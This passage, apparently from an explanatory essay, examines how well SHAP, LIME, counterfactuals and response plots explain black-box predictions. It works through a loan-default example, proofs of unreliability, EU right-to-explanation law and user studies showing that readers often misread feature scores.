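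Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores and the background average add up to the prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's score depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients.

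The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some background cases fall outside the range of changes the applicant is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range while varying independently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

A model with income as its only feature illustrates the proof. The applicant earns $50,000 and has a predicted risk of 40 per cent. The background data contain two people, who earn $20,000 and $80,000 and have predicted risks of 25 and 35 per cent. Income's score is the applicant's risk of 40 per cent minus the background average risk of 30 per cent, or +10 percentage points.

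Suppose that as income rises from $45,000 to $55,000, the predicted risk rises from 35 to 45 per cent in one model and falls from 45 to 35 per cent in another. Both predict 40 per cent at $50,000, so if they also agree about the two background people, both give income a score of +10. The applicant would benefit from a higher income only under the second model, but the two scores are identical. The score can also change while the effect of changing the applicant's income stays the same. If the two background people had risks of 45 and 55 per cent, the score would be −10, even if the model's predictions around $50,000 were unchanged.

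By the theorem, this can be done for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant. For any rule a reader uses to interpret the score, there are models on which the rule does no better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The scores can't establish that conclusion, though it may still be correct.

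This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with random a, they prove that under certain conditions the score has the wrong sign for the model's direction at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained neural networks on five tables and three sets of images. In each case they changed one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the explanation showed which direction raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

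The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the model is linear, the scores identify its behaviour correctly. Gradients give the right answer for small enough changes, but not necessarily for a rise of $10,000 in income. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete in the required sense, although LIME often failed in the experiments too. It also doesn't apply to the loan model, because that model's features have only two values.

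The most useful solution is to query the model directly. One query shows what our applicant's predicted risk would be without high debt. To check whether a model responds to income anywhere between $50,000 and $70,000, the analyst can try random incomes in that range. If the model responds to income in at least a tenth of the range, 22 queries have a 90 per cent chance of finding the response.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model repeatedly works if there is a limit to how steeply its output can change. It takes many queries when several features change together. In their example of ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, about 20,000 queries gave a 90 per cent chance of detecting that the model was using them. Repeated querying therefore suits a specific question about a few features better than an open-ended search through a large model.

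### Whether a post hoc explanation must be unfaithful

Rudin's more general objection to explaining black boxes is that the explanation must be wrong somewhere if the black box is still needed. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, the lender could make its predictions from the explanation alone.

Critics say that an explainer offers plausible reasons for a prediction that may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection. In what Fleisher considers its strongest form, critics argue that the simple model produced by a method such as LIME probably can't provide much understanding, because it computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion.

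Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules have no effect on one another. A more accurate equation exists, but the simpler law is close enough in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better than before. Fleisher also cites a model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These false assumptions remove other influences so that one pattern becomes visible. He argues that LIME's linear model can do the same for a black box by leaving out what matters little in the case being explained.

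The loan model partly supports his view. The predictions rebuilt from its two curves are wrong for all four applicants, but with a cut-off of 50 per cent they lead to the right decision every time. They also correctly show that both problems raise the risk, but they don't show how much the effect of high debt depends on late payments. This simplification is harmless for someone who wants to know whom the lender refuses, but it would mislead someone deciding which debt to pay off first or how much difference it would make.

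One weakness of the comparison with the gas law is that physicists know under which conditions the law fails, while LIME's coefficients come with no such information. Fleisher himself says that an explanation must be highly faithful, and that a lender who owes an applicant a reason must give the one that drove the decision. His defence is therefore convincing only for explanations that someone has checked against the model for the kind of case and question at hand. He also notes that the same comparison with scientific models has led other researchers to doubt that most post hoc methods provide understanding.

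Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. For example, "Without the late payments, the predicted risk would have been 20 per cent" is correct for our applicant, but it can't replace the black box because it doesn't show what the model would predict for anyone else.

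## What to tell the reader about the explainer

The loan applicant with both problems could receive three different numbers for the same late payments. SHAP gives 21.25 points when the background data contain all four kinds of applicant. The equally weighted linear fit gives 35. Removing the late payments from the file and querying the model again gives 50. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

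The 21.25 is the number of points SHAP assigns to the late payments, out of the 37.5 by which this applicant's predicted risk exceeds the average of 32.5 per cent. The 35 is the average effect of late payments on applicants with low debt (20 points) and high debt (50 points). The 50 is the difference between this applicant's predicted risk with the late payments (70 per cent) and without them (20 per cent).

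An applicant who sees only "late payments: 21.25" will probably assume that the risk would be 21.25 points lower without them, at 48.75 per cent. The same assumption about the 35 gives a risk of 35 per cent, but the model's actual prediction without late payments is 20 per cent. The error is harmless if the cut-off is 50 per cent, since all three figures would mean approval. With a cut-off of 30 per cent, either wrong figure would convince the applicant that the lender would have refused the loan even without the late payments.

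The reader needs to know what the number compares as well as which method produced it. SHAP also gives 35 if the reference is an applicant with neither the late payments nor the debt, but then the 35 is a share of a 60-point gap. The partial dependence curve rises by 35 too. A clear explanation could read: "Your predicted risk is 37.5 points above the average applicant's. Your late payments account for 21.25 of those points and your debt for 16.25. These shares don't show how far the risk would fall without either problem."

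### What each explanation needs beside it

The table gives the minimum for the main kinds of explanation. Response plots here include partial dependence, individual and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves.

| Explanation | Question it answers | What the reader must be told | Tempting wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME score | How does the prediction change with this feature, on average, among altered copies of this case? | What change the score stands for, how far the copies stray from the case, and how well the line fits | "Without this feature, my prediction would change by exactly this much", or "zero means the model ignores it" |
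| SHAP score | What share of the gap between this prediction and the background average goes to this feature? | Who is in the background data, their average prediction, the units, and how the explainer fills in hidden features | "Changing this feature would move the prediction by this much", or "this feature causes defaults" |
| Response plot | What does the model predict as this feature alone changes? | Whether a line shows one case or an average, and where the real cases lie; for ALE, that the height is not a prediction | "The average line applies to me", or "people like this exist all along the line" |
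| Heat map | Where does hiding part of the image change the output? | Which output the map explains, what the colours measure, and what replaced the hidden parts | "The model saw there what I see there" |
| Counterfactual | What change to the input would have changed the decision? | That other changes might also work, and that everything else, including the model, stays the same | "If I do this, they will approve me next time" |

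The units matter most for SHAP, because many programs report scores in log odds. A score of 0.7 on that scale doubles the odds, raising a risk of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, but a risk of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent. A reader who mistakes 0.7 for percentage points will think the feature hardly matters.

Counterfactuals are the easiest of the five to put into words, but misreading one can do an applicant the most harm. An applicant told that lower debt would have led to approval may spend their savings on paying it off. If the lender's model also counts savings, the new application will show lower savings as well as lower debt, and the counterfactual covered only the change in debt. The lender may also have retrained the model by then.

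### Scores and causes

All of these explanations describe the model, but readers can easily mistake them for facts about the world. Suppose some applicants lose their jobs, miss payments and then default. A record of late payments helps the model predict default, so the explainer gives it a high score, although the job loss caused the default. If a clerk deleted an applicant's record by mistake, the predicted risk would fall from 70 to 20 per cent, but the applicant would be no better able to repay.

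The lender can make the same mistake. It might see the score, send every borrower a reminder before each payment is due, and expect defaults to fall. That would work if people default because they forget to pay, but not if they have run out of money. The model could give identical predictions in both situations, so no explainer that only queries the model can distinguish them. The lender would have to send reminders to some borrowers and compare their default rate with that of borrowers who got none.

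Wording affects whether readers take an explanation to be about the model or about the applicant's life. "Late payments increase your risk of default" suggests the latter, but the lender has checked only the model. "The model predicts a higher risk for people with late payments on record" is more accurate.

### Plots in familiar units

Response plots need less explaining than scores if both axes show quantities the reader already knows. On a plot of predicted risk in per cent against yearly income in dollars, applicants can find their own income and read off the height of the line. If the line is the applicant's own individual curve, that height is the risk the model would predict with this income and everything else in the file unchanged. Readers don't need to know about background data or kernel widths. A SHAP score's bar also has a scale in points, but readers can't interpret its length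 until they know where it starts.

This advantage disappears if the analyst leaves income in the standardised form the model received, such as 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. ALE curves also lose much of it. Their vertical axis is in percentage points, but the curves are centred on zero, so a value such as minus 8 can't be read as a predicted risk. The individual curve is a better choice for an applicant. ALE suits analysts who are working with correlated features.

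However, plots require more skill with graphs. To see the interaction in the loan model's two lines, the reader has to compare how steeply they rise. Someone who compares only their heights will learn only that high debt means a higher risk. Writing "+20" and "+50" beside the lines helps, but it turns part of the plot back into scores.

The caption still needs two warnings. The first is that the partial dependence plot for late payments shows an average, since readers would naturally assume its 35-point rise applies to them. The second is that a curve can cover impossible cases. An income curve for a 19-year-old student may run up to $200,000, far above the income of any such student in the data. The analyst can make that part of the line dotted and explain why: "The dotted part describes people unlike any in our records."

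### How much a reader has to know

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) conclude in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, that readers need working knowledge of an explainer to interpret its output correctly. They base this partly on a case of their own, in which they trained boosted trees to detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The model used features of individual connections, such as port numbers, duration and bytes sent. They then explained its predictions for 140 connections, 40 of which it had misclassified.

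LIME gave every feature a very low weight for almost all of these connections. Nadeem and colleagues say the low weights mean that LIME has low confidence about the prediction given its surroundings. They reject the conclusion an analyst would intuitively draw, that nothing nearby changes the prediction and so similar connections should get the same label.

Their own reading is doubtful, though, and they don't test it. A LIME weight is the slope of a fitted line and doesn't measure confidence. It can be near zero for different reasons. If a model outputs 5 for every input, the slope is zero, and the analyst's intuition that the input doesn't matter is right. If the model is |x| and the case to explain is x = 0, a line fitted to the model's outputs at the whole numbers from −2 to 2 also has a slope of zero, because the falling and rising halves cancel out. But here the intuition is wrong,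 because moving x by 2 in either direction changes the output by 2. The program's penalty on large coefficients can also shrink weights. To tell these cases apart, the reader needs to know how much the predictions varied among the altered copies and how well the line fitted them.

Their conclusion gets some support from the fact that specialists can dispute what a zero means, and from other results in the same case. For one harmless connection that the model had flagged as malicious, SHAP gave its largest score, 0.23, to a feature called "state", while LIME gave that feature 0.01. Across the 140 connections, the two methods' top three features disagreed by 25.5 per cent. An analyst who thinks both methods measure "importance" cannot make sense of these differences.

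Even when readers know the explainer, they also need the training data to make sense of some explanations. In another case, the model missed a malicious connection, and SHAP attributed this mostly to port 3389, which people use to control computers remotely. Attackers often target this port, but most of the computers that used it in the training data were harmless, which explained the attribution. Nadeem and colleagues therefore recommend reading feature scores together with the data.

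Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) claim the opposite in *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training. They say its twelve forms of explanation require no technical knowledge to understand. Three are based on features: scores for each feature, plots of the output across a feature's values, and displays of how two features interact. Three use examples, including counterfactuals, and two use rules or decision trees. The other four provide the input, the output, the dataset and the model's performance as background information.

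From existing techniques, Jin and colleagues selected forms of explanation that they judged a layperson could understand, leaving out those that refer to things like gradients or neurons. They then made cards showing each form in four tasks, from health, safety, finance and education, and used them in interviews and card-sorting exercises with 32 laypeople. This is a good way to learn what people want from an explanation and what they like or dislike about each form. But someone can pick the card with feature scores, and give sensible reasons for it, while mistakenly believing that a score of 21.25 means a fall of 21.25 points.

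The two positions are closer than they look. Jin and colleagues are right that anyone can read a bar chart in which "late payments" has a longer bar than "high debt", while Nadeem and colleagues are concerned with what people infer from the lengths. A loan applicant doesn't need the formula for Shapley values but does need to know that the score is a share of the gap between their prediction and an average, just as someone reading a thermometer needs to know whether it shows Celsius or Fahrenheit.

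What a reader needs to know also depends on the task. An engineer looking for faults needs to know how an explainer can fail as well as what its numbers mean. Jin and colleagues contrast a house seller who wants to raise the value of her property with an estate agent who wants to know why the model's valuation differs from his own. SHAP scores might help the agent, because his question is about the model, if he knows which houses make up the background data. The seller can't learn from a high score for a second bathroom whether building one would pay, because that depends on buyers.

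### Features people recognise

One way to reduce the burden is to build the explanation from features that people understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and the other for predicting from medical measurements who smokes. For each model, the researchers took the ten most informative features, kept the five that people understood best, and compared the result with a model that used the five most informative.

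Using the more understandable features changed accuracy little in four comparisons, from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2. In the medical data, people rated "hearing (left)" the hardest feature to understand, probably because they didn't know what the numbers measured. The generated explanations have the same problem. One cites a customer's "tenure of 6487.79" with no unit. Others say that the contract category is not "One year", because the program had split the type of contract into several yes-or-no columns. Readers therefore need to know a feature's unit and possible values, as well as recognize its name. For our lender, that means saying how late a payment must be to count and how far back the record goes.

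That study didn't test the explanations on users. Later in the year, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) ran a user test with the same two datasets in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. A fixed template turned SHAP scores into sentences that named the features supporting the prediction and then those counting against it. Sixty people saw pairs of explanations for the same case and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the version with understandable features in 185 of 300 choices on the telephone data and 200 of 300 on the medical data. After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the probability of this preference at about 65 and 72 per cent respectively.

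Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable version scored only 1.03 points higher on the telephone data and 0.08 higher on the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. People may notice a difference only when they see both versions side by side, which an applicant never does. Both tests relied on people's sense that they had understood, and nobody had to use an explanation to work anything out.

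Replacing features changes the model, so the usual guarantee that an explainer leaves accuracy unchanged doesn't apply. In the second study, the two five-feature models had almost the same balanced accuracy (which counts smokers and non-smokers equally) on the medical data, at about 75.5 per cent. A forest using all 24 medical features averaged 83.1 per cent. Choosing familiar features barely reduced accuracy, but cutting the list to five appears to have lowered it by more than seven points. There was no such loss on the telephone data.

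A lender could keep all its features and mention only the familiar ones, but the explanation might leave out what mattered most. The lender could instead add up the scores of related columns and report one total for "type of contract". Rossberg and colleagues suggest combining such columns in their first study, but warn that this would make the explanation less faithful. With SHAP, for example, the total would still be right, but readers might not see that two large scores had cancelled each other out.

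### Tutorials and pictures

If a score needs a comparison to make sense, a short tutorial can supply it before the reader sees their own result. The tutorial could use the loan model. It would show a table of the four kinds of applicant and their predicted risks, and the reader would use it to find how much the risk changes for someone with both problems when the late payments disappear. The answer is 50 points. The tutorial would then show the SHAP score of 21.25 for the same applicant and explain why the two numbers differ. This takes a few minutes and, unlike a description of the algorithm, addresses the mistake the reader is most likely to make.

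Nadeem and colleagues provide a longer tutorial for people who build models, using their botnet data to show how to find features that the model should not rely on. In one step, they take a harmless connection that the model had classified as malicious with a probability of 65 per cent and move its start time back four weeks. The model then classifies it as harmless with a probability of 94 per cent. This shows that the model has learned when the recorded attacks took place. The tutorial is a worked example, not an experiment, so measuring how much better people read explanations afterwards would require a comprehension test.

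Pictures can show what an explainer did to get its answer. *Visual Explanations of the Explainers*, an undated draft by Wanniarachchi, Cook and colleagues, illustrates four methods on a map of a two-feature model, with colours marking the predicted category. SHAP appears as two arrows from the case, one along each axis, whose lengths show the scores. LIME appears as a magnified neighbourhood with the black box's predictions and the line that LIME fitted to them. A counterfactual is a second point across the boundary between categories. An anchor, an if-then rule, is a box in which most cases get the same prediction.

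The LIME picture is probably the most useful, because it shows the reader whether the line follows the black box's boundary. It also helps the reader avoid misreading a number in the table. Around one of the six cases in the draft, every nearby point gets the same prediction, so the neighbourhood is all one colour in the picture. The researchers treat both features as equally important there and enter 0.5 for each. A reader who saw only the table would assume that both features matter, although no change within that neighbourhood affects the prediction.

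The SHAP arrows could create a new misunderstanding, because an arrow pointing right looks like advice to move right. The researchers note that the arrows don't necessarily push the case anywhere. The pictures also don't settle which method to rely on. All four methods agreed on the most important feature in only one of the six cases, and the draft leaves blank how the researchers identified that feature for counterfactuals and anchors. The approach is also hard to extend beyond two features, and the draft includes no test with readers.

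### Text and chat from language models

Many people would rather read a sentence than a chart, and language models can write one for every applicant. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, the 2026 work that averages LIME's R² over test cases, automates this step. The generated text may misdescribe the explainer's scores, which may already misdescribe the black box.

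Given the applicant's prediction of 70 per cent, the average of 32.5 and the two SHAP scores, a language model could write that the risk would have been 48.75 per cent without the late payments. The sentence is fluent and the subtraction is correct, but the black-box model predicts 20 per cent in that case. The language model could also add that late payments suggest poor financial planning, a reason that isn't in the scores. A template like the one Rossberg and colleagues used can't add reasons this way, because it only fills in names and values. Its fixed sentences can still mislead every reader in the same way if whoever wrote them misunderstood the scores.

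The one real advantage of chat is that applicants can ask the question they care about. If they ask what would happen if they paid off their debt, the answer is 30 per cent, which the SHAP scores don't contain, so the chat program has to be able to query the black box. A lender can also have a separate program check every number in each draft against the explainer's output or a new query before the applicant sees it. This check would catch the 48.75 but probably not the remark about financial planning, so the lender also needs to limit which reasons the text may give.

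Errors may also be harder for readers to spot in text than in a chart of unexplained scores, which looks as though it needs explaining. Rossberg and colleagues note in their first study that explanations in natural language can lead people to trust a system too much and to think of it as human.

### What EU law requires

For some decisions, European Union law requires an explanation that the affected person can understand. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, she asked for meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it provided even suggested that her credit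 standing was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects, have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest such decisions, and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons.

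A bare list of SHAP scores would probably fail this test, since an applicant who doesn't know what 21.25 refers to can't argue with it. The words "actually applied" also matter for explainers. They suggest that a simple explanation isn't enough if it is wrong about the model, as a badly fitting LIME line can be. For the loan applicant, a notice along these lines would have a better chance:

"We refused your application because our model predicted a 70 per cent risk of default, and our limit is 50. The model used your record of late payments and your level of debt. It would have predicted 20 per cent if you had the same debt but no late payments, and 30 per cent if you had the same late payments but low debt. We would have approved your application in either case. If either entry in your file is wrong, please tell us."

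Every predicted risk in the explanation comes from querying the model directly, and the last sentence gives the applicant a way to contest the decision. If the model used a hundred features, the lender would have to choose which changes to mention, and that choice could mislead the applicant.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring of individuals. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.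 The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

The right in Article 86 should already apply, even though the EU amended the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the amended text that Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. However, the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the main duties for Annex III systems don't start until 2 December 2027. The postponed part of the Act includes most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court or regulator settles the point,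 it is safer for a lender to provide the explanations now.

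## Testing whether readers understand explanations

To find out whether refused applicants understand its notice, the lender has to show it to people like them and ask questions that have right answers. Whoever writes such a notice already knows what every number in it means, so it can look clear to the writer even if applicants don't understand it.

### Building the test

The test needs questions about what the explanation states and questions about what it leaves open, for which the right answer is "can't tell from this explanation". Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, introduced this distinction to identify readers who draw conclusions the explanation doesn't support.

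Suppose the lender shows people the earlier SHAP explanation without its closing warning. In that explanation, late payments account for 21.25 of the 37.5 points above average, and debt accounts for 16.25. Readers then judge each statement in the table as true, false or impossible to tell.

| Statement | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments account for more of the gap than debt does | True | The reader can't compare the two scores |
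| Debt accounts for more than half of the gap | False | The reader doesn't see that the scores are shares of 37.5 |
| Without the late payments, this applicant's risk would be 21.25 points lower | Can't tell | The reader takes a share of the gap for the effect of a change |
| Late payments add 21.25 points for everyone who has them | Can't tell | The reader takes a score for one applicant as a general rule |

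The third statement is false, since the loan model's prediction would fall by 50 points, but nobody could work that out from the two scores. If the model were additive and nobody in the background data had late payments, the prediction would fall by 21.25 points.

A reader who guesses at random gets a third of the answers right, and one who always answers "can't tell" gets every open question right and the rest wrong. Neither score means much alone. One solution is to pair the questions and count a pair only if both answers are right. Guessing then succeeds one time in nine, and always answering "can't tell" never does.

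The lender should also ask people how sure they are of each answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. An applicant who is certain that the risk would fall by only 21.25 points is more likely to act on that mistake than one who has doubts.

To compare formats, the lender has to use the same model and applicant for each, assign people to formats at random, and change one thing at a time. If a SHAP bar chart does better than a paragraph about LIME's coefficients, the reason could be the format or the method. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) treats format and method as separate variables in a study of a tool that assesses cancer risk, and measures comprehension separately from trust.

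Small tests can easily mislead. If 60 of 100 people understand one format and 50 of another 100 understand a second, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points in favour of the second format to 24 points in favour of the first. With 400 people per format and the same percentages, the interval runs from 3 to 17 points in favour of the first.

### Why asking people whether they understood is not enough

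People often think they understand a subject much more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking readers whether an explanation made sense to them is quicker than testing them, but they may say yes without having understood it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), looked for this illusion in non-technical readers of explanations that, like SHAP's, divide a single prediction among its features. Xuan and colleagues report that these readers overestimated how much they had learned and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases. In the loan example, a reader who generalized this way would take 21.25 as the score for anyone with late payments, although an applicant who has only late payments gets 13.75.

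A smaller study shows that people's ratings can be far from their performance. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik built an interface for SHAP scores and asked 16 people to imagine lending their own money to strangers. A table listed the loan applications and coloured each cell red if the feature raised the predicted risk of default and green if it lowered it. Box plots showed how much the score for each feature value varied between applicants, and short texts explained what everything meant.

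After exploring the interface for 10 to 15 minutes, the participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others. They then used the box plots to predict the model's output for six applications. Eleven people had given themselves at least a 4, but only six of them predicted better than random guessing.

The quiz wasn't especially hard, since Chromik had chosen applications with at most two unusual scores. One participant said that the red and green "seemed simple and helpful at first" but that the features seemed to be related in random ways. Interactions between features look random to someone who expects each feature to have a fixed effect. With only 16 participants and no group that worked without the interface, the study can't show whether the explanations helped, but it does show that a lender would have been wrong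 to rely on what these participants said about their own understanding.

People can also underrate their own understanding. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment with a university admissions algorithm in which showing people its inner workings improved their test results but not how well they felt they understood it.

### What readers fail to notice is missing

Xuan and colleagues asked both kinds of question of 200 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 79 per cent said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning algorithms, and about 70 per cent had no technical education or job.

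Half of them saw explanations of a logistic regression and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models used medical measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a disease. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation in random order:

- A bar chart of feature importance showed how much the model relied on each feature overall.
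- A decision surface showed how the prediction for one person would change with two of the features, while the rest stayed the same.
- A counterfactual said, for example, that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.
- The model's structure was either the tree itself or the regression's equation with a table of its coefficients.

Each explanation came with one statement that it settled and one that it left open. The importance chart for the logistic regression, for example, showed that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars ignored the direction of the effects. The decision surface showed what would happen if this person's glucose rose to 135, but not whether glucose and BMI were the most influential features for this person, because the researchers had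 picked the two features at random from those the model used.

| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients.)

Guessing would have given 33 per cent correct answers in every cell. Three of the four explanations fall below that in the right-hand column, so people weren't guessing. Most of them believed they could infer an answer from the explanation when they couldn't. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. People found the decision surface the easiest explanation, but at most 24 per cent can have answered both questions about it correctly.

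Readers made these errors even though the explanations described the models correctly. Xuan and colleagues chose transparent models so that they could be sure of this. With a black box, a reader's wrong answer might come from an explanation that was wrong about the model.

The study can't show that visual explanations are easier to understand than feature-based ones, though. The importance chart was global and the decision surface was local, so they needed different questions. For the surface, people had to find a point on a map and read its colour, while for the regression's equation they had to work out how lower glucose and BMI would change the risk. A difference between 85 and 50 per cent may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

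The counterfactual's 53 per cent also reflects a difficulty with one statement, which claimed that changing the BMI alone to 30 would have been enough for a low-risk prediction. The expected answer was "false", but this follows only if the reader knows that a counterfactual gives the smallest change that works. Otherwise, "cannot infer" is a sensible answer. For example, our lender could truthfully tell the applicant with both problems that the loan would have gone through with no late payments and low debt, even though either change alone would have been enough.

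### Whether easy explanations mislead more

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. With the decision surface and the importance chart, readers did best on information the explanations stated and worst on information they left out. With counterfactuals, readers did worse on the stated information but best on what was left out.

The pattern may also arise because some confused readers choose "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know". They would get the stated question wrong and the open question right without having noticed any limit of the explanation. This could produce part of the difference if counterfactuals confused people more than the surface did. The researchers found that people with low confidence chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times against 1.88, but this check compares people rather than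 explanations, so it doesn't rule out confusion as a cause. Only the counterfactual's lead on the open questions was statistically significant. Model structure did about as badly as the two easier explanations.

The finding about individual readers is better supported. People who did well on questions about stated content did not do significantly better on the open questions than people who did badly. A lender that tests only whether applicants can read the numbers will therefore learn little about whether they draw false conclusions from the numbers.

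Readers' confidence is not a reliable sign that they have understood an explanation. On questions about what the explanation stated, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly. On questions the explanation left open, people who answered wrongly were more confident, significantly so for feature importance and model structure. The wording may account for part of this, since choosing "cannot infer" sounds like admitting doubt.

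Ratings of the explanations had the same defect. On a seven-point scale for ease of understanding, the decision surface scored about 0.9 points higher than the counterfactual and 2.3 points higher than the model's structure. These ratings matched how well people understood what the explanations showed, but did not reflect whether they also drew conclusions the explanations didn't support.

People with more education did better on both kinds of question. Those with a technical background did better only on questions about stated content, averaging 2.74 correct answers out of four, compared with 2.46 for those without one.

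### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

SHAP's software can draw the same scores in several ways. For the loan applicant, a bar chart has one bar of 21.25 points and another of 16.25. A waterfall plot puts the bars end to end, so they climb from the average of 32.5 to 53.75 and then to the prediction of 70. A force plot puts all the scores in one horizontal strip, with features that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. Unlike an ordinary bar chart, the waterfall and force plots show how the scores add up to the prediction.

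*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested whether this extra information helps. The 546 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a twelve-feature model's predictions of house prices in Boston. Each participant saw two of the three kinds of chart and answered nine questions about each.

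Some questions were about which features were most important. Others were about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, or what several features did together. The table shows the probability that a typical participant in the first experiment would answer correctly, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Chart | Which features matter most | Direction of effects | Combined effects |
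|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The experiment showed no clear difference between the bar chart and the waterfall plot. The seven-point gap on combined effects could easily be due to chance. Collaris and colleagues planned for only enough participants to detect medium-sized differences, so the waterfall plot could still have a small advantage. They tentatively recommend bar charts for their simplicity.

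Force plots seemed worse, mainly for people who saw one first. People who had already used one of the other charts did about as well with the force plot. The second experiment used new designs, with the waterfall running from top to bottom and the force plot showing positive effects on the right. Overall results barely changed, but the force plot no longer looked much worse than the others. The second experiment therefore doesn't fully support the researchers' statement that force plots were "consistently worse".

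People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but got slightly fewer answers right. People used to working with graphs did no better than others. The ratings were still somewhat useful, since people who found a chart more informative also tended to score higher with it.

All three charts show the same SHAP scores through the lengths of bars or arrows. The experiments therefore compare ways of drawing a feature-based explanation. They do not test how such explanations compare with response plots or heat maps.

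### The one question about what a SHAP score means

Most of the nine questions required people only to read the chart. One required them to say what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", but 91 per cent of participants said that the price would rise or fall.

This matches the interpretation that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable for flexible models. It is also the mistake most likely to matter to an applicant deciding what to change. Difficulty reading charts doesn't explain the low score, since about 87 per cent could pick out the most important feature from a bar chart.

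Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants answered from common sense. Participants probably already knew that more crime tends to lower house prices, so they may not have looked at the chart at all. If so, their answers were about house prices in Boston, although the question was about the model.

Another question shows that such a test is hard to write. People had to find the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount "if considered by the model". They were apparently meant to add scores to the average until they passed that amount. But the sum doesn't give the model's average prediction when only those features are known. In the loan example, adding the 21.25 points for late payments to the average of 32.5 gives 53.75, whereas the average prediction for people with late payments is 50. If asked which features put the risk above 52 per cent, someone who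 added the bars would answer "late payments alone" and be wrong about the model.

The researchers repeated their analysis without this question and the one about increasing a feature, because scores on both were very low. The results of their chart comparison did not change. But the question about increasing a feature is the most informative of the nine for judging whether people understand SHAP.

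### Readers with technical training

Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use interpretability tools, and Chromik cites the study for its finding that even experts misunderstood SHAP's charts. Experienced engineers struggled to interpret the output and often took it at face value. An expert who does this can do more damage than an applicant, because the expert may go on to change or approve the model.

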